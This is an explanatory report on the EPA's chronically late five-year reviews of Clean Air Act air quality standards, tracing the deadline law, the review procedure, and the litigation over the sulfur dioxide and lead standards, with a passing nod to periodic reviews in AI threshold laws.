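# Missed Deadlines for Reviewing Clean Air Act Air Quality Standards, and What They Suggest for AI Threshold Laws

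## What the Clean Air Act requires every five years

Under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on six common outdoor air pollutants: ozone, particulate matter (fine particles are often called soot), carbon monoxide, lead, sulfur oxides and nitrogen oxides. These limits are called the National Ambient Air Quality Standards, or NAAQS. Since 1977, Congress has required EPA to review all of them every five years and revise any that no longer reflect the science. EPA has rarely finished on time, and has often finished only after being sued. Lawmakers now writing rules for artificial intelligence also face the problem of legal thresholds becoming outdated, and some have likewise chosen to require periodic reviews.

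### The standards and the health test

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. § 7409) governs air quality standards. Before EPA can set a standard for a pollutant, it must publish "air quality criteria," which survey what scientists know about the pollutant's effects. The criteria are not themselves limits, but EPA must base the standard on them.

Each pollutant then gets a primary standard, which protects public health, and a secondary standard, which protects public welfare. Public welfare includes effects on soils, water, crops, wildlife, visibility, and climate, as well as damage to property. The two standards can be identical or quite different, and EPA sometimes reviews them separately.

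EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency’s Process* (2024), the agency's guide to its own reviews, divides a standard into four elements: the substance that monitors measure, the averaging time, the statistical form and the level. For example, the primary standard for sulfur oxides has a level of 75 parts per billion of sulfur dioxide. To see whether a monitoring site meets it, EPA takes the highest one-hour average of each day, finds the 99th percentile of those daily peaks for each year, and averages three years of results. The site passes if that average is 75 or below. EPA can therefore tighten or loosen a standard in a review without changing its level.

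The Administrator, who heads EPA, must judge that meeting a primary standard is "requisite to protect the public health," with "an adequate margin of safety." EPA takes "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. The margin of safety allows both for inconclusive evidence about known harms and for harms that researchers have not found yet, but it does not require EPA to aim for zero risk. For some pollutants, including ozone and particulate matter, scientists know of no concentration above zero that is clearly harmless, so the Administrator has to choose a limit even though the evidence gets weaker as the concentration falls. Two Administrators can lawfully choose different limits after reading the same studies.

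In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that section 109(b) bars EPA from considering the cost of implementing a standard when it makes that choice. An appeals court had already ruled in 1981 that EPA may not consider whether a standard is technologically feasible or whether every area can attain it. Those questions come up later, when states write their plans for meeting the standard and EPA enforces it. EPA publishes a cost estimate with a major proposal, but the Administrator may not use it in the decision.

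In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to national air standards, rejected industry groups' best attempt to get around *Whitman*. Congress told EPA to make such revisions "as may be appropriate," and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that "appropriate," in a different part of the Act, requires at least some attention to cost. Industry groups argued that EPA must therefore weigh cost when deciding whether to revise a standard, even though it must ignore cost when setting the new level. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Congress had tied "appropriate" to the health test in section 109(b), and that Justice Scalia, who wrote both *Whitman* and *Michigan*, had himself distinguished the two provisions. The court also noted that considering cost at the first step would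 have the same effect as considering it at the second.

The rule against considering cost probably contributes to the missed deadlines, though this is an inference. An Administrator who finishes a review and finds the standard too weak cannot refuse to tighten it because of the expense, but does not face that decision until the review is finished.

### Section 109(d)(1), clause by clause

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA Administrator "shall complete a thorough review" of both the scientific criteria and the standards based on them by December 31, 1980, and "at five-year intervals thereafter." "Shall" makes the review mandatory, and "complete" means that EPA must finish it by each deadline, not just start it. Congress didn't define "thorough."

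After the review, the Administrator "shall make such revisions" in the criteria and standards, and issue such new standards, as are appropriate under section 108, which governs the criteria, and section 109(b), which contains the health and welfare tests. The review is therefore compulsory, but revision is required only when appropriate. If the Administrator reasonably concludes that the existing standard still passes the test, keeping it unchanged completes the review. EPA often does this. It kept its 2008 lead standard in 2016, its 2010 nitrogen oxides standard in 2018 and its 2010 sulfur dioxide standard in 2019, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). But if the evidence shows that a standard no longer protects public health, the Administrator must revise it.

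The second sentence allows the Administrator to review and revise the criteria, or issue new standards, "earlier or more frequently" than every five years. Congress did not repeat the word "thorough" here, and in *Kentucky* the D.C. Circuit relied on that omission when it held that EPA may revise a standard between reviews without first doing a thorough review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced in *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) that business groups and 25 states had petitioned the Supreme Court on August 28, so that reading may not last.

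Section 109 sets no consequence for missing a deadline. EPA keeps applying the old standard, and no stricter default replaces it. Pressure to finish a review has to come from elsewhere, and in practice it has mostly come from lawsuits.

### Why Congress added the duty in 1977

Since 1970, section 109(b) of the Clean Air Act had allowed EPA to revise a primary standard "in the same manner as promulgated," but the Act set no deadline for EPA to review the standards. Congress added deadlines in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, which President Carter signed on August 7 of that year.

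Congress began re-examining the 1970 law in 1975. Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) traces the need for change to the law's ambitious clean-up deadlines, which had come due and proved unrealistic in many respects. Congress still set new deadlines in the amendments. It also had at least one specific gap in mind, short exposures to nitrogen dioxide. The amendments gave EPA six months to reissue its criteria on exposures of three hours or less, and a year to set a standard for them unless the Administrator found no significant evidence that one was needed.

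The D.C. Circuit describes the general duty as "an action-forcing device" that keeps the standards from falling too far behind the evidence. The judges inferred that purpose from the wording of the statute, not from the 1977 committee reports, so their description is weaker evidence of what Congress intended than it sounds. But it is hard to see what other purpose a recurring deadline to "complete" a review could have.

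### Two ways to count the deadline

It sounds easy to say when a review is due. There are in fact two methods, and they can give answers years apart.

One method uses the dates set by the statute, which fall every five years from December 31, 1980, through December 31, 2025, for a total of ten so far. These dates are the same for every pollutant and do not move, even if EPA finished the previous review late.

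The other method, which is more common in practice, is to add five years to the date EPA last completed a review of that pollutant. It's convenient because it requires only that date, and it matches the ordinary meaning of "every five years." Each pollutant then has its own deadline, which resets whenever EPA completes a review.

The two ways of counting can give very different results for lead. EPA last completed a lead review in 2016. Counting five years from that review, the next was due in 2021 and is now about five years late. On the fixed calendar, how late EPA is depends on which deadline the 2016 review counts toward. If it was the review due by the end of 2020, done early, EPA missed nothing until December 31, 2025. If it was the review due by the end of 2015, done late, EPA has missed two deadlines in a row.

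Neither method is always stricter. Suppose EPA finished a review on time in 1980 and then finished every later review of the same pollutant exactly three years late by the add-five method. It would complete five reviews, in 1988, 1996, 2004, 2012 and 2020, while the fixed calendar required eight over the same period. The add-five method would show a modest, steady delay but not the three missing reviews, because each late finish pushes back all the later due dates. The fixed calendar, however, allows long gaps between reviews. EPA could finish one review in January 2016, credit it to the 2020 date, finish the next in December 2025, and be on time for both with almost ten years in between.

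The fixed calendar is closer to what Congress wrote. The five-year intervals run from a specific date, and Congress gave EPA's scientific advisers a parallel schedule, starting on January 1, 1980, so that their recommendations would arrive about a year before the Administrator's deadline. That one-year lead holds only if both schedules stay fixed. However, lateness figures for these reviews usually use the add-five method, so they tend to understate how many reviews EPA has skipped.

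An early revision without a thorough review does not restart the clock under either method. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Kentucky*, EPA must still do the thorough review due in the fifth year.

### The steps of a review

The Clean Air Act sets a few requirements for how EPA carries out a review but generally leaves the procedure to the Administrator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). EPA set out the following sequence in December 2024.

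The review begins with a Call for Information in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, asking the public to send EPA relevant studies. If the subject is complicated or there is a lot of new research, EPA may also hold a workshop. Staff then write an Integrated Review Plan in three volumes. The first contains the history of the standard and the expected timeline, including any court order or consent decree that affects the timeline. The second lists the questions the review must answer and the plan for surveying the science. The third contains the plan for calculating risks, and it generally comes out alongside the draft survey of the science so that staff can take the newest evidence into account.

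EPA then prepares the survey itself, the Integrated Science Assessment. EPA has published these assessments since 2008 in place of Air Quality Criteria Documents, according to its history of the series. They serve legally as the "criteria" in section 109. Staff search the literature published since the last assessment, judge the quality of each study, and grade the evidence linking the pollutant to each effect on a five-step scale, from "causal relationship" to "not likely to be a causal relationship." A separate preamble, which EPA (2026) updated in July, describes the general method and covers matters such as peer review.

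In the risk and exposure assessment, EPA uses the evidence to estimate harm. For ozone, EPA has modeled how often children with asthma would breathe harmful concentrations while exercising if the air in their city only just met the standard. For lead, it has estimated how many IQ points young children would lose. EPA repeats the calculation for alternative standards. EPA can skip this step or reuse the last review's figures when little has changed.

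Staff pull all this together in a policy assessment, which sets out the options that the evidence supports and is meant to "bridge the gap" between the science and the Administrator's decision. The assessment also provides a historical record of when EPA's own staff concluded that a standard was no longer good enough.

Outside scientists read nearly all of these documents in draft. The 1977 amendments required the Administrator to appoint an independent committee of seven, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which must include a physician, a representative of the state air pollution agencies and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. For each review, EPA usually adds a panel of specialists in the pollutant. The panel comments on the plans, then reviews the draft assessments in public meetings and writes a report on them, but only the seven CASAC members vote on whether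 to adopt it. Their letter on the policy assessment also advises the Administrator whether to keep or change the standard. The Administrator may reject the advice but must publish the reasons if the rule differs from it in any important respect, and a later challenger can use that record.

Congress also told the committee to advise on the economic and energy effects of different ways of meeting the standards. EPA normally doesn't ask for that advice during a review, since the Administrator couldn't lawfully use it there.

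The last phase is an ordinary federal rulemaking. EPA drafts a proposed decision and usually sends it to the White House budget office, which circulates it to other agencies for about 90 days. EPA then publishes the proposal, usually holds at least one hearing, and takes written comments for 45 to 90 days. It must respond to every significant comment. The draft final decision generally goes through the same interagency review before the Administrator signs it, and publication in the Federal Register completes the review of the standard. If the second interagency review also takes 90 days, the two reviews and the comment period add up to seven and a half to nine months, not counting the time to draft the decisions and read the comments.

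Commenters often submit studies published after the science assessment closed. EPA reviews these only provisionally, to see whether they would change its conclusions enough to reopen the criteria. If not, the studies wait for the next assessment, so a late start to the next review further delays full consideration of the newest evidence.

EPA could in theory cut much of this process, since it designed most of the steps itself and has redesigned them repeatedly. EPA's *Historical Information on the NAAQS Review Process* records changes in 2006 aimed at efficiency, further adjustments in 2007 and, on CASAC's recommendations, in 2008, the return of the policy assessment under Administrator Lisa Jackson in 2009, and a 2018 memo from Administrator Scott Pruitt that focused particularly on timeliness. But the 2007 change added a round of CASAC review, and the 2009 change restored a document that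 an earlier redesign had removed. EPA also has a good reason to build a detailed record. The D.C. Circuit gives "an extreme degree of deference" to an agency's evaluation of scientific data, but it still checks that EPA considered the relevant factors and explained its reasoning. A shortcut that saves a year can lead to a longer delay if the court sends the rule back.

### Deadline suits and challenges to finished standards

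Section 304 of the Act is the main remedy for a missed deadline. Any person may sue the Administrator in federal district court for failing to perform a duty that the Act does not leave to the Administrator's discretion. The plaintiff must first send EPA notice of the claim and wait 60 days, which gives EPA time to act or start negotiating.

The five-year review fits this procedure unusually well. Much of what EPA does involves judgment, which district judges can't second-guess under section 304, but whether it has missed the December 31 deadline is a matter of fact. Once EPA has missed the date, it has little defense on liability, and the main dispute is over how much more time it should get. The judge can declare that EPA has broken the law and order it to finish by a particular day. The Administrator still decides the outcome of the review and may end it without changing the standards.

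The two sides often settle first. They agree on a schedule, typically with one date for the proposal and another for the final decision, and the judge enters the agreement as a consent decree. After that, EPA has a court-ordered deadline as well as a statutory one, and a judge is already in place to enforce it.

A 2026 lawsuit under section 304 shows how this mechanism works, though it concerned a step that comes after the review. Once EPA tightens a standard, it must identify the areas that violate it. In April, a group of state and local governments sued in the Northern District of California because EPA had not done this for its 2024 fine particle standard (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). In July, the court rejected EPA's case for going slower and ordered it to name the areas by February 6, 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*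 (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, which was on the winning side.

A challenge to a finished standard goes straight to the D.C. Circuit under section 307, and the petitioner generally has 60 days from publication to file. Industry groups and some states argue that a standard is too strict, while health groups and other states argue that it is too weak. Sometimes both sides sue over the same rule. The judges decide questions of legal authority for themselves. On the science, they ask only whether the Administrator's choice was reasonable, so they can uphold a standard even if the evidence would also have supported a different one. If the rule fails, they can set it aside, but they don't write a new standard.

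A health group may have to bring both kinds of suit. If it wins a deadline order and EPA finishes the review but keeps the old standard, the group has to sue again in the D.C. Circuit to argue that the standard is unlawful. That second case has no five-year limit. When EPA decided in December 2020 to keep its fine particle standard unchanged, several groups petitioned for review, and the D.C. Circuit put their case on hold at EPA's request. The case was still on hold in June 2026, more than one five-year review cycle after EPA's decision.

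## The sulfur dioxide suits and what a court can order

The distinction between suing over a deadline and suing over a standard comes largely from a dispute about sulfur dioxide. In 1985, environmental groups and several states asked a federal judge to make EPA tighten its limits on the gas. In 1989 they won only an order that EPA finish deciding whether to tighten them. EPA did not tighten the health standard until 2010, or adopt a limit aimed at acid rain, the main issue in the 1985 case, until 2024.

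### The 1971 limits and the 1985 suit

Sulfur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and other fuels that contain sulfur. It can tighten the airways of people with asthma within minutes, and in the atmosphere it turns into acids that damage lakes, forests and buildings. EPA set its first sulfur dioxide limits in April 1971. The primary standard allowed an average of 140 parts per billion (ppb) over 24 hours and 30 ppb over a year. The secondary standard allowed 500 ppb over three hours, and EPA did not design it to deal with acid rain.

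EPA began its first review in October 1979, fifteen months before the deadline. According to the Federal Register (1993) notice of a later decision, EPA went through three drafts of the criteria before CASAC approved them in December 1981. EPA then prepared an addendum on new studies and a staff paper, and CASAC sent its letter on the staff paper in August 1983. After considering this material, EPA decided in 1984 not to propose any change to the standards. It took no official public action, so opponents had no decision to challenge in the D.C. Circuit.

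The Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and others sued in federal court in New York the next year. They asked the judge to order EPA to issue stricter standards, not just to make a decision. They argued that EPA had in effect already found the old standards inadequate. Its revised criteria described the damage from acid deposition in some detail, as did a three-volume "Critical Assessment" in 1984 and 1985. If EPA's own evidence made revision "appropriate," they argued, section 109(d)(1) required the agency to revise the standards.

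Judge Edelstein dismissed the case on April 19, 1988. According to ELR's summary of his ruling, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1988), he held that the Act requires periodic review but leaves revision to EPA's discretion. A week later, EPA issued its *Proposed Decision Not To Revise the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (1988). EPA said it would be "premature and unwise" to prescribe acid rain controls until scientists knew more. The plaintiffs then dropped the primary standard from their appeal and pursued only the secondary one.

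### Why the judge could order a decision but not a revision

On appeal, the Second Circuit rejected both sides' positions in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1989). EPA claimed that it could do nothing. It argued that the D.C. Circuit could not review its silence because silence is not an "action," and that a district judge could not order a decision because revising a standard is discretionary. The majority refused to accept this "bureaucratic twilight zone," in which EPA could evade much of the Act by never announcing a decision. Section 109(d)(1) sets a deadline, and courts generally treat a duty with a stated deadline as mandatory. The majority concluded that EPA had to make some formal decision, and that a district judge could order it to do so.

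The plaintiffs' argument failed because the words "as may be appropriate" call for the Administrator's judgment. The judges also objected that an order to "revise" would mean little unless it told EPA what to revise the standard to. To give such an order, the district judge would have to write criteria for the new standard and decide whether EPA had met them, and those questions belong to the D.C. Circuit.

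The plaintiffs had a good precedent from 1976, when the same appeals court ordered EPA to add lead to its list of harmful pollutants, which committed EPA to setting a lead standard. But EPA had conceded in that case that lead was harmful enough to list, so listing it required no further judgment. The 1976 court had not told EPA what the lead standard should be. In the sulfur dioxide case, the majority admitted that its distinction was "somewhat artificial" but thought it was needed to keep district judges from deciding scientific questions.

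Because EPA had by then proposed a decision, the court sent the case back for an order requiring the agency to complete the process. Whether the result was wrong, "even egregiously wrong," would be a matter for the D.C. Circuit to decide.

Judge Mahoney dissented, arguing that the plaintiffs should petition EPA to revise the standard and, if it refused, challenge the refusal in the D.C. Circuit. He also pointed out that EPA could meet any five-year deadline by announcing that no revision was appropriate yet and that it would act later if developments warranted. EPA had just proposed to do roughly that. The majority answered that the deadline applies to making a decision, whatever the decision is. That answers the legal point, but Mahoney was right that the duty requires little. In April 1993, four years after the ruling, EPA formally decided that revising the secondary standard was "not appropriate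 at this time." Congress had meanwhile passed its own program to cut sulfur dioxide emissions, in the 1990 amendments to the Act.

### Five-minute bursts and the 1996 decision

The plaintiffs had dropped the primary standard from the appeal, so it required another lawsuit. The American Lung Association sued in 1992, and EPA issued a new proposal in 1994 and its final decision on May 22, 1996.

By then the dispute was almost entirely about averaging time. People with asthma can react to sulfur dioxide within five minutes while exercising, but such short exposures barely change a 24-hour average. A five-minute burst of 600 ppb on an otherwise clean day raises the day's average by only about 2 ppb, and the 24-hour limit was 140 ppb. EPA had asked for comments on a one-hour limit of 400 ppb in 1988 and a five-minute limit of 600 ppb in 1994.

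In EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Sulfur Oxides* (1996), Administrator Carol Browner accepted much of the case for a new limit. In laboratory studies, a quarter or more of volunteers with mild or moderate asthma who breathed 600 ppb of sulfur dioxide during exercise had clear changes in lung function, larger than their normal daily variation. She agreed that the effects would be enough to make many people interrupt an activity or take medication, and that repeated episodes were "significant from a public health standpoint." EPA's estimates implied that 68,000 to 166,000 people had a total of 180,000 to 395,000 exposures a year to bursts of at least 500 ppb.

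These estimates were shaky. An industry study with better emissions data covered four types of source and lowered the estimated exposures from them by about nine-tenths. Direct measurements showed that the problem was concentrated in a few places. Of 63 monitors near pollution sources, 26 recorded at least one burst above 600 ppb, and eight of those, in four communities, recorded 25 or more each. Browner concluded that the bursts were too "localized, infrequent and site-specific" to justify a national standard. EPA kept the 1971 limits and said it would help states deal with the hot spots.

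The lung association and the Environmental Defense Fund challenged the decision and won in the D.C. Circuit's *American Lung Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998). The judges accepted EPA's numbers and calculated that 41,500 people, a quarter of 166,000, might react to the bursts each year. They found no explanation of why that was not a public health problem. They did not accept calling the bursts local as an explanation, since "all pollution is local and site-specific" in some sense.

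The court did not order a five-minute standard. It said Browner "may well be within her authority" to decide that 41,500 people or fewer did not warrant a national rule, so long as she explained the test she was using. It also set no date for the explanation. EPA asked for comment on a program for the hot spots before the ruling and published further notices in May 1998 and January 2001. Those are the last two notices from before the next review listed in EPA's *Sulfur Dioxide (SO2) Air Quality Standards*. EPA still had not given the explanation when the five-year deadline passed in 2001.

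### The 2005 suit and the one-hour standard

The Center for Biological Diversity and others filed another deadline suit in September 2005, which prompted EPA to act. EPA formally opened a review in May 2006, and the court entered a schedule in 2007. As amended in 2008, the order required the Administrator to sign a final rule by June 2, 2010. EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Dioxide* (2010), published on June 22, replaced both 1971 health limits with a one-hour standard of 75 ppb.

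The evidence had grown since 1996. EPA now found that 5 to 30 percent of exercising volunteers with asthma had at least moderate loss of lung function at 200 to 300 ppb, well below the 600 ppb at issue in the 1990s. Studies in cities that met the old standards had also linked sulfur dioxide to emergency room visits and hospital admissions.

EPA chose a one-hour average as a practical but imperfect way to limit shorter peaks. An hour with a single five-minute burst of 600 ppb and otherwise clean air averages 50 ppb, which would pass, though a plume strong enough to cause such a burst will often raise levels for the rest of the hour too. The old and new limits use different averaging times, so the change is hard to express as a percentage, but it was the first real tightening of the health standard in 39 years.

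The old limits had also affected what EPA measured. The number of sulfur dioxide monitors fell from about 1,496 in 1980 to 488 in 2008. In 2006 EPA dropped most of its minimum monitoring requirements, partly because concentrations were far below the 1971 limits. EPA had to write new monitoring rules along with the new standard.

A court challenge to the 2010 rule failed, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court decision leaves EPA air safeguard in place*. EPA next reviewed the standard under a consent decree in a 2016 suit over a missed deadline. In February 2019 the agency kept the 75 ppb limit, concluding that this level protected people with asthma against exposures as short as five minutes, according to EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Oxides* (2019).

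### How late the reviews were

Nitrogen dioxide, which comes from vehicles and power plants, has much the same regulatory history. EPA kept its annual standard in October 1996, as NCASI's *Final Decision to Retain Existing National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (1996) reported to the paper industry. The 2005 suit covered this pollutant too, and in February 2010 EPA added a one-hour limit of 100 ppb. It kept both limits in 2018.

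The table counts lateness for the primary standards from one Federal Register publication to the next, except in the first row, where the statute sets the due date.

| Pollutant | Due | Finished | Years late | What forced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide | December 1980 | May 1996 | 15.4 | Suits in 1985 and 1992 | Kept |
| Sulfur dioxide | May 2001 | June 2010 | 9.1 | 2005 suit | New one-hour limit, 75 ppb |
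| Sulfur dioxide | June 2015 | March 2019 | 3.7 | 2016 suit | Kept |
| Nitrogen dioxide | October 2001 | February 2010 | 8.3 | 2005 suit | New one-hour limit, 100 ppb |
| Nitrogen dioxide | February 2015 | April 2018 | 3.2 | 2016 suit | Kept |

The delays got shorter, but EPA completed only three reviews of the sulfur dioxide health standard from 1980 through 2020, when the fixed calendar called for nine.

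Evidence lag, the time between EPA's staff or CASAC finding a standard inadequate and EPA tightening it, is harder to measure here because the starting point is unclear. The fairest is May 1996, when the Administrator accepted that repeated reactions were significant for public health. The lag to the 2010 rule is then 14 years, and EPA spent most of it without a review under way. Counting from December 1986, when EPA staff reported "clearer indications" of significant effects in people with asthma at 600 to 750 ppb and above, gives 23 and a half years. But the staff were describing harm from short peaks, which is not quite the same as calling the standard inadequate, and doctors disagreed throughout the 1990s about whether a brief, reversible reaction mattered. Counting from the staff's August 2009 assessment, which addressed adequacy directly, gives ten months, but that understates the delay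 because the assessment came eight years after the review was due.

### The secondary standards and the 2022 suit

EPA's next decision on acid rain, which the 2005 suit also forced, came in March 2012, almost 14 years late. EPA reviewed the secondary standards for nitrogen and sulfur oxides together and again kept the existing limits (EPA, *Sulfur Dioxide*, 2021). This time it conceded that those limits did not adequately protect ecosystems from acid deposition, but it said the science was too uncertain to support a new limit. The D.C. Circuit upheld that reasoning in 2014.

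The next review was due in 2017. EPA finished the science assessment in October 2020 but had not proposed a decision by April 13, 2022, when the Center for Biological Diversity and the Center for Environmental Health sued in the Northern District of California. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* also covered the secondary standards for particulate matter, whose review was due in March 2018. They argued that the 2020 assessment strengthened the case for revision. For example, it classified the link between nitrogen deposition and changes in soil chemistry as causal, up from "likely" causal.

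But unlike the plaintiffs of 1985, they did not rest their case on that evidence. They claimed that the deadlines had passed and EPA had not done what section 109(d)(1) requires. They could quote a 1992 Second Circuit ruling that the section is "a categorical mandate that deprives EPA of all discretion" over timing. The 1989 opinion had been less clear, because it tied EPA's duty partly to the revised criteria and the Critical Assessment.

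The parties settled on a consent decree that required a final decision by December 10, 2024, but did not specify what EPA should decide. In April 2024, according to EPA's planning document for fiscal year 2025, the agency proposed to revise the sulfur oxides standard and keep the other two. EPA finalized those decisions by the decree's date, seven and a half years after the deadline the plaintiffs had calculated. It replaced the three-hour sulfur dioxide limit of 500 ppb with an annual average of 10 ppb, measured over three years, to reduce the sulfur that falls on soils and waters. The new limit came more than 12 years after EPA conceded that the old one was inadequate, and 39 years after the first plaintiffs asked a judge to order a new one.

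## Thirty years without a revised lead standard

EPA set its first limit on lead in outdoor air in October 1978 and did not change it until October 2008. It started a review in the mid-1980s and updated its summary of the science, but never announced a decision. EPA opened the next review in November 2004, five months after an environmental group and a couple from a Missouri smelter town sued the agency for missing its review deadline.

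### A limit designed to prevent anemia

In *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008), the rule that replaced the 1978 limit, EPA explained how it had set that limit. The agency had wanted to protect young children from anemia. It decided that no child should have more than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood (µg/dL), and that the average for young children should be no higher than 15. It then subtracted the lead that children got from sources other than air and converted the rest into an air concentration. The result was 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³), averaged over a calendar quarter, for both the primary and the secondary standard.

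In 1978, EPA called an average blood lead level of 15 µg/dL safe. From the 1980s on, it collected increasingly strong evidence that levels of 10 to 15 µg/dL, and possibly lower ones, were associated with slower development and lower IQ.

EPA studied this evidence extensively, issuing new criteria and an addendum in 1986, an analysis of exposure and health risk in 1989, and a supplement to the criteria in 1990. Later in the review, its staff offered the Administrator a range of 0.5 to 1.5 µg/m³, using the second-highest monthly average in three years. The range included the existing number, so the staff hadn't quite declared it inadequate, but they thought the evidence could support cutting it by two-thirds.

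EPA then dropped the matter. It later cited "significantly changed circumstances" since it listed lead as a pollutant in 1976. In 1991 it adopted a broad lead strategy that focused mainly on sources other than air, which it considered a greater risk, and on getting more areas to meet the existing air standard. That year it also cut its drinking water limit for lead from 50 to 15 parts per billion.

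Those priorities were reasonable, and EPA could have cited them in a formal decision to keep the standard. The Second Circuit had required a formal decision in the sulfur dioxide case only a year or two earlier. EPA later told the Missouri court that it had chosen not to revise the lead standard. The plaintiffs replied that nobody could know what EPA had intended, because it had never published a decision.

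### The Missouri suit

The Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued EPA on May 27, 2004, together with Leslie and Jack Warden of Herculaneum, Missouri. Leslie Warden had lived near the town's Doe Run lead smelter until the previous month, according to *Missouri Environmentalists Sue EPA Over Lead Rules* (Weber, 2004). The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that EPA had broken the law and to order the agency to review the lead standard and, if appropriate, revise it.

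EPA agreed that it had failed to do the review, so the two sides disagreed only about the schedule. The plaintiffs wanted a final decision by May 30, 2006. EPA proposed June 26, 2009, more than four and a half years after it had opened the review. An association of battery recyclers, whose members could face a tighter limit, joined the case and supported EPA's schedule.

EPA argued that lead was unusually complicated because people take it in from air, food, water, soil, dust and paint, and that its schedule was the shortest possible. It also cited an earlier ruling that courts should not order officials to do the impossible. Judge E. Richard Webber of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri answered in his *Memorandum and Order* (2005) that this protection was for officials who had worked diligently and in good faith. EPA had given no reason for missing the deadline,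 and he found that it had "blatantly disregarded Congress' mandate."

But Webber also rejected the plaintiffs' schedule. Some of its dates had already passed while the case was pending, and he thought a punishing timetable would produce poor work and repeated requests for more time. After looking at how long EPA had taken over other complex rules, he wrote his own schedule, with a final decision due by September 1, 2008, about ten months earlier than EPA wanted. EPA had argued that he could not set deadlines for steps that the Act does not require, but he still set deadlines for the draft and final versions of the criteria and the staff paper, and for the proposal.

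One of these interim deadlines was for the staff paper, the forerunner of today's policy assessment. In 2007 EPA asked to replace the paper with a notice in the Federal Register and to move the deadline from November 1 to November 30. The plaintiffs objected that EPA's new review process gave political appointees a larger role at the expense of scientists. In the court's *Memorandum and Order* (2007), Webber declined to judge the new process, but he refused the request because EPA's own choice to change its procedures wasn't an exceptional circumstance. EPA published the staff paper on November 1, and the Administrator signed the notice five weeks later. The deadline therefore let the public see what the staff recommended before the Administrator set out his options.

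The final deadline moved twice, both times with the plaintiffs' agreement. In April 2008 the judge extended it by two weeks, according to the court's *Notice of Electronic Filing* (2008). When it lengthened the comment period, EPA (2008) explained that the two sides had since jointly asked for another month because the proposal raised so many complex issues. EPA signed the final rule on the new due date, October 15, 2008, about six weeks later than Webber had first ordered.

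### From lead in air to IQ points

By 2008, scientists could not identify any blood lead level that was clearly safe for children. In their staff paper, EPA staff first tried the 1978 method with new numbers. They took 2 µg/dL as the lowest average at which studies appeared to show harm and estimated that sources other than air already accounted for 1.0 to 1.4 of that, leaving 0.6 to 1.0 µg/dL for lead from air. They put the air-to-blood ratio, the rise in blood lead for each extra microgram of lead per cubic meter of air, at 3 to 5 and perhaps as high as 10. A ratio of 3 to 5 would put the limit between about 0.12 and 0.33 µg/m³. The staff concluded that the evidence pointed to a standard "lower by an order of magnitude or more."

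Administrator Stephen Johnson preferred a method that did not need a safe blood level. He estimated how many IQ points children would lose on average from lead in air at a given limit, and then decided how large a loss the standard should prevent. The calculation has two steps. At a limit of 0.15 µg/m³ and a ratio of 7, air adds about 1.05 µg/dL to a child's blood. Johnson assumed that each µg/dL costs 1.75 IQ points, so the loss is about 1.8 points. EPA published the results for a range of limits and ratios:

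| Limit (µg/m³) | IQ points lost, ratio of 5 | Ratio of 7 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Johnson chose 2 IQ points as the loss to prevent and 7 as the central air-to-blood ratio, which led him to a limit of 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter. These estimates apply to children exposed to air at the limit, most of whom live near a source of lead. The average American child would lose much less.

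The result depends heavily on which studies are used. The figure of 1.75 points was the median of four analyses of between 48 and 193 children each. EPA chose these analyses because the children's blood lead was closest to that of American children at the time. Some commenters preferred a larger set of studies with a median of 0.9 points. With that figure, a limit of 0.30 would also have kept the loss under 2 points. EPA replied that lead does more damage per microgram at low levels, so studies of children with much more lead in their blood would understate the harm. That is a good reply, though the exact slope at low levels was still uncertain.

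Johnson acknowledged that the 2-point target was harder to defend on scientific grounds. Public health experts had no accepted rule for how much IQ loss is too much. In the proposal he had suggested a range of 1 to 2 points, and a 1-point target would have given a limit of about 0.08.

CASAC's lead panel called the existing standards "totally inadequate" in March 2007 and unanimously recommended a limit no higher than 0.2 µg/m³ as a monthly average. Johnson followed the advice on the level but used a rolling three-month average, which allows lower months to offset a high one. EPA made the secondary standard identical because it lacked the data to set a separate one. A battery recyclers' group sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 2010, including EPA's decision to focus on the children likely to be exposed at the limit.

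### How much the old limit mattered

While the 1978 standard was in force, American children's average blood lead fell from about 15 µg/dL in 1976–1980 to between 1 and 2 in 2000–2004. EPA attributes a 98 percent drop in lead emissions between 1970 and 2003 to the removal of lead from gasoline, which it required under other parts of the Act. Limits on lead in paint and plumbing also helped. By 1988–1991 the median for young children had fallen to 3.5 µg/dL. Most of the improvement had therefore come by the time EPA abandoned its review, and a lower air standard could have done little more for most children.

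Industry groups made a version of this argument in 2008. They said the remaining risk came mostly from old paint and past emissions, so a tighter limit would bring no meaningful benefit. EPA accepted that other sources mattered but disagreed that the risk from air was small.

The old limit mattered more near smelters, battery recyclers and other sources. EPA's risk assessment used peak monthly averages of 0.56 µg/m³ for Cleveland, 0.31 for Chicago and 0.17 for Los Angeles. These were far below the old limit, so it gave the cities no reason to cut lead further. They were above the new limit of 0.15, although that limit applies to a three-month average, which is not directly comparable with a single month.

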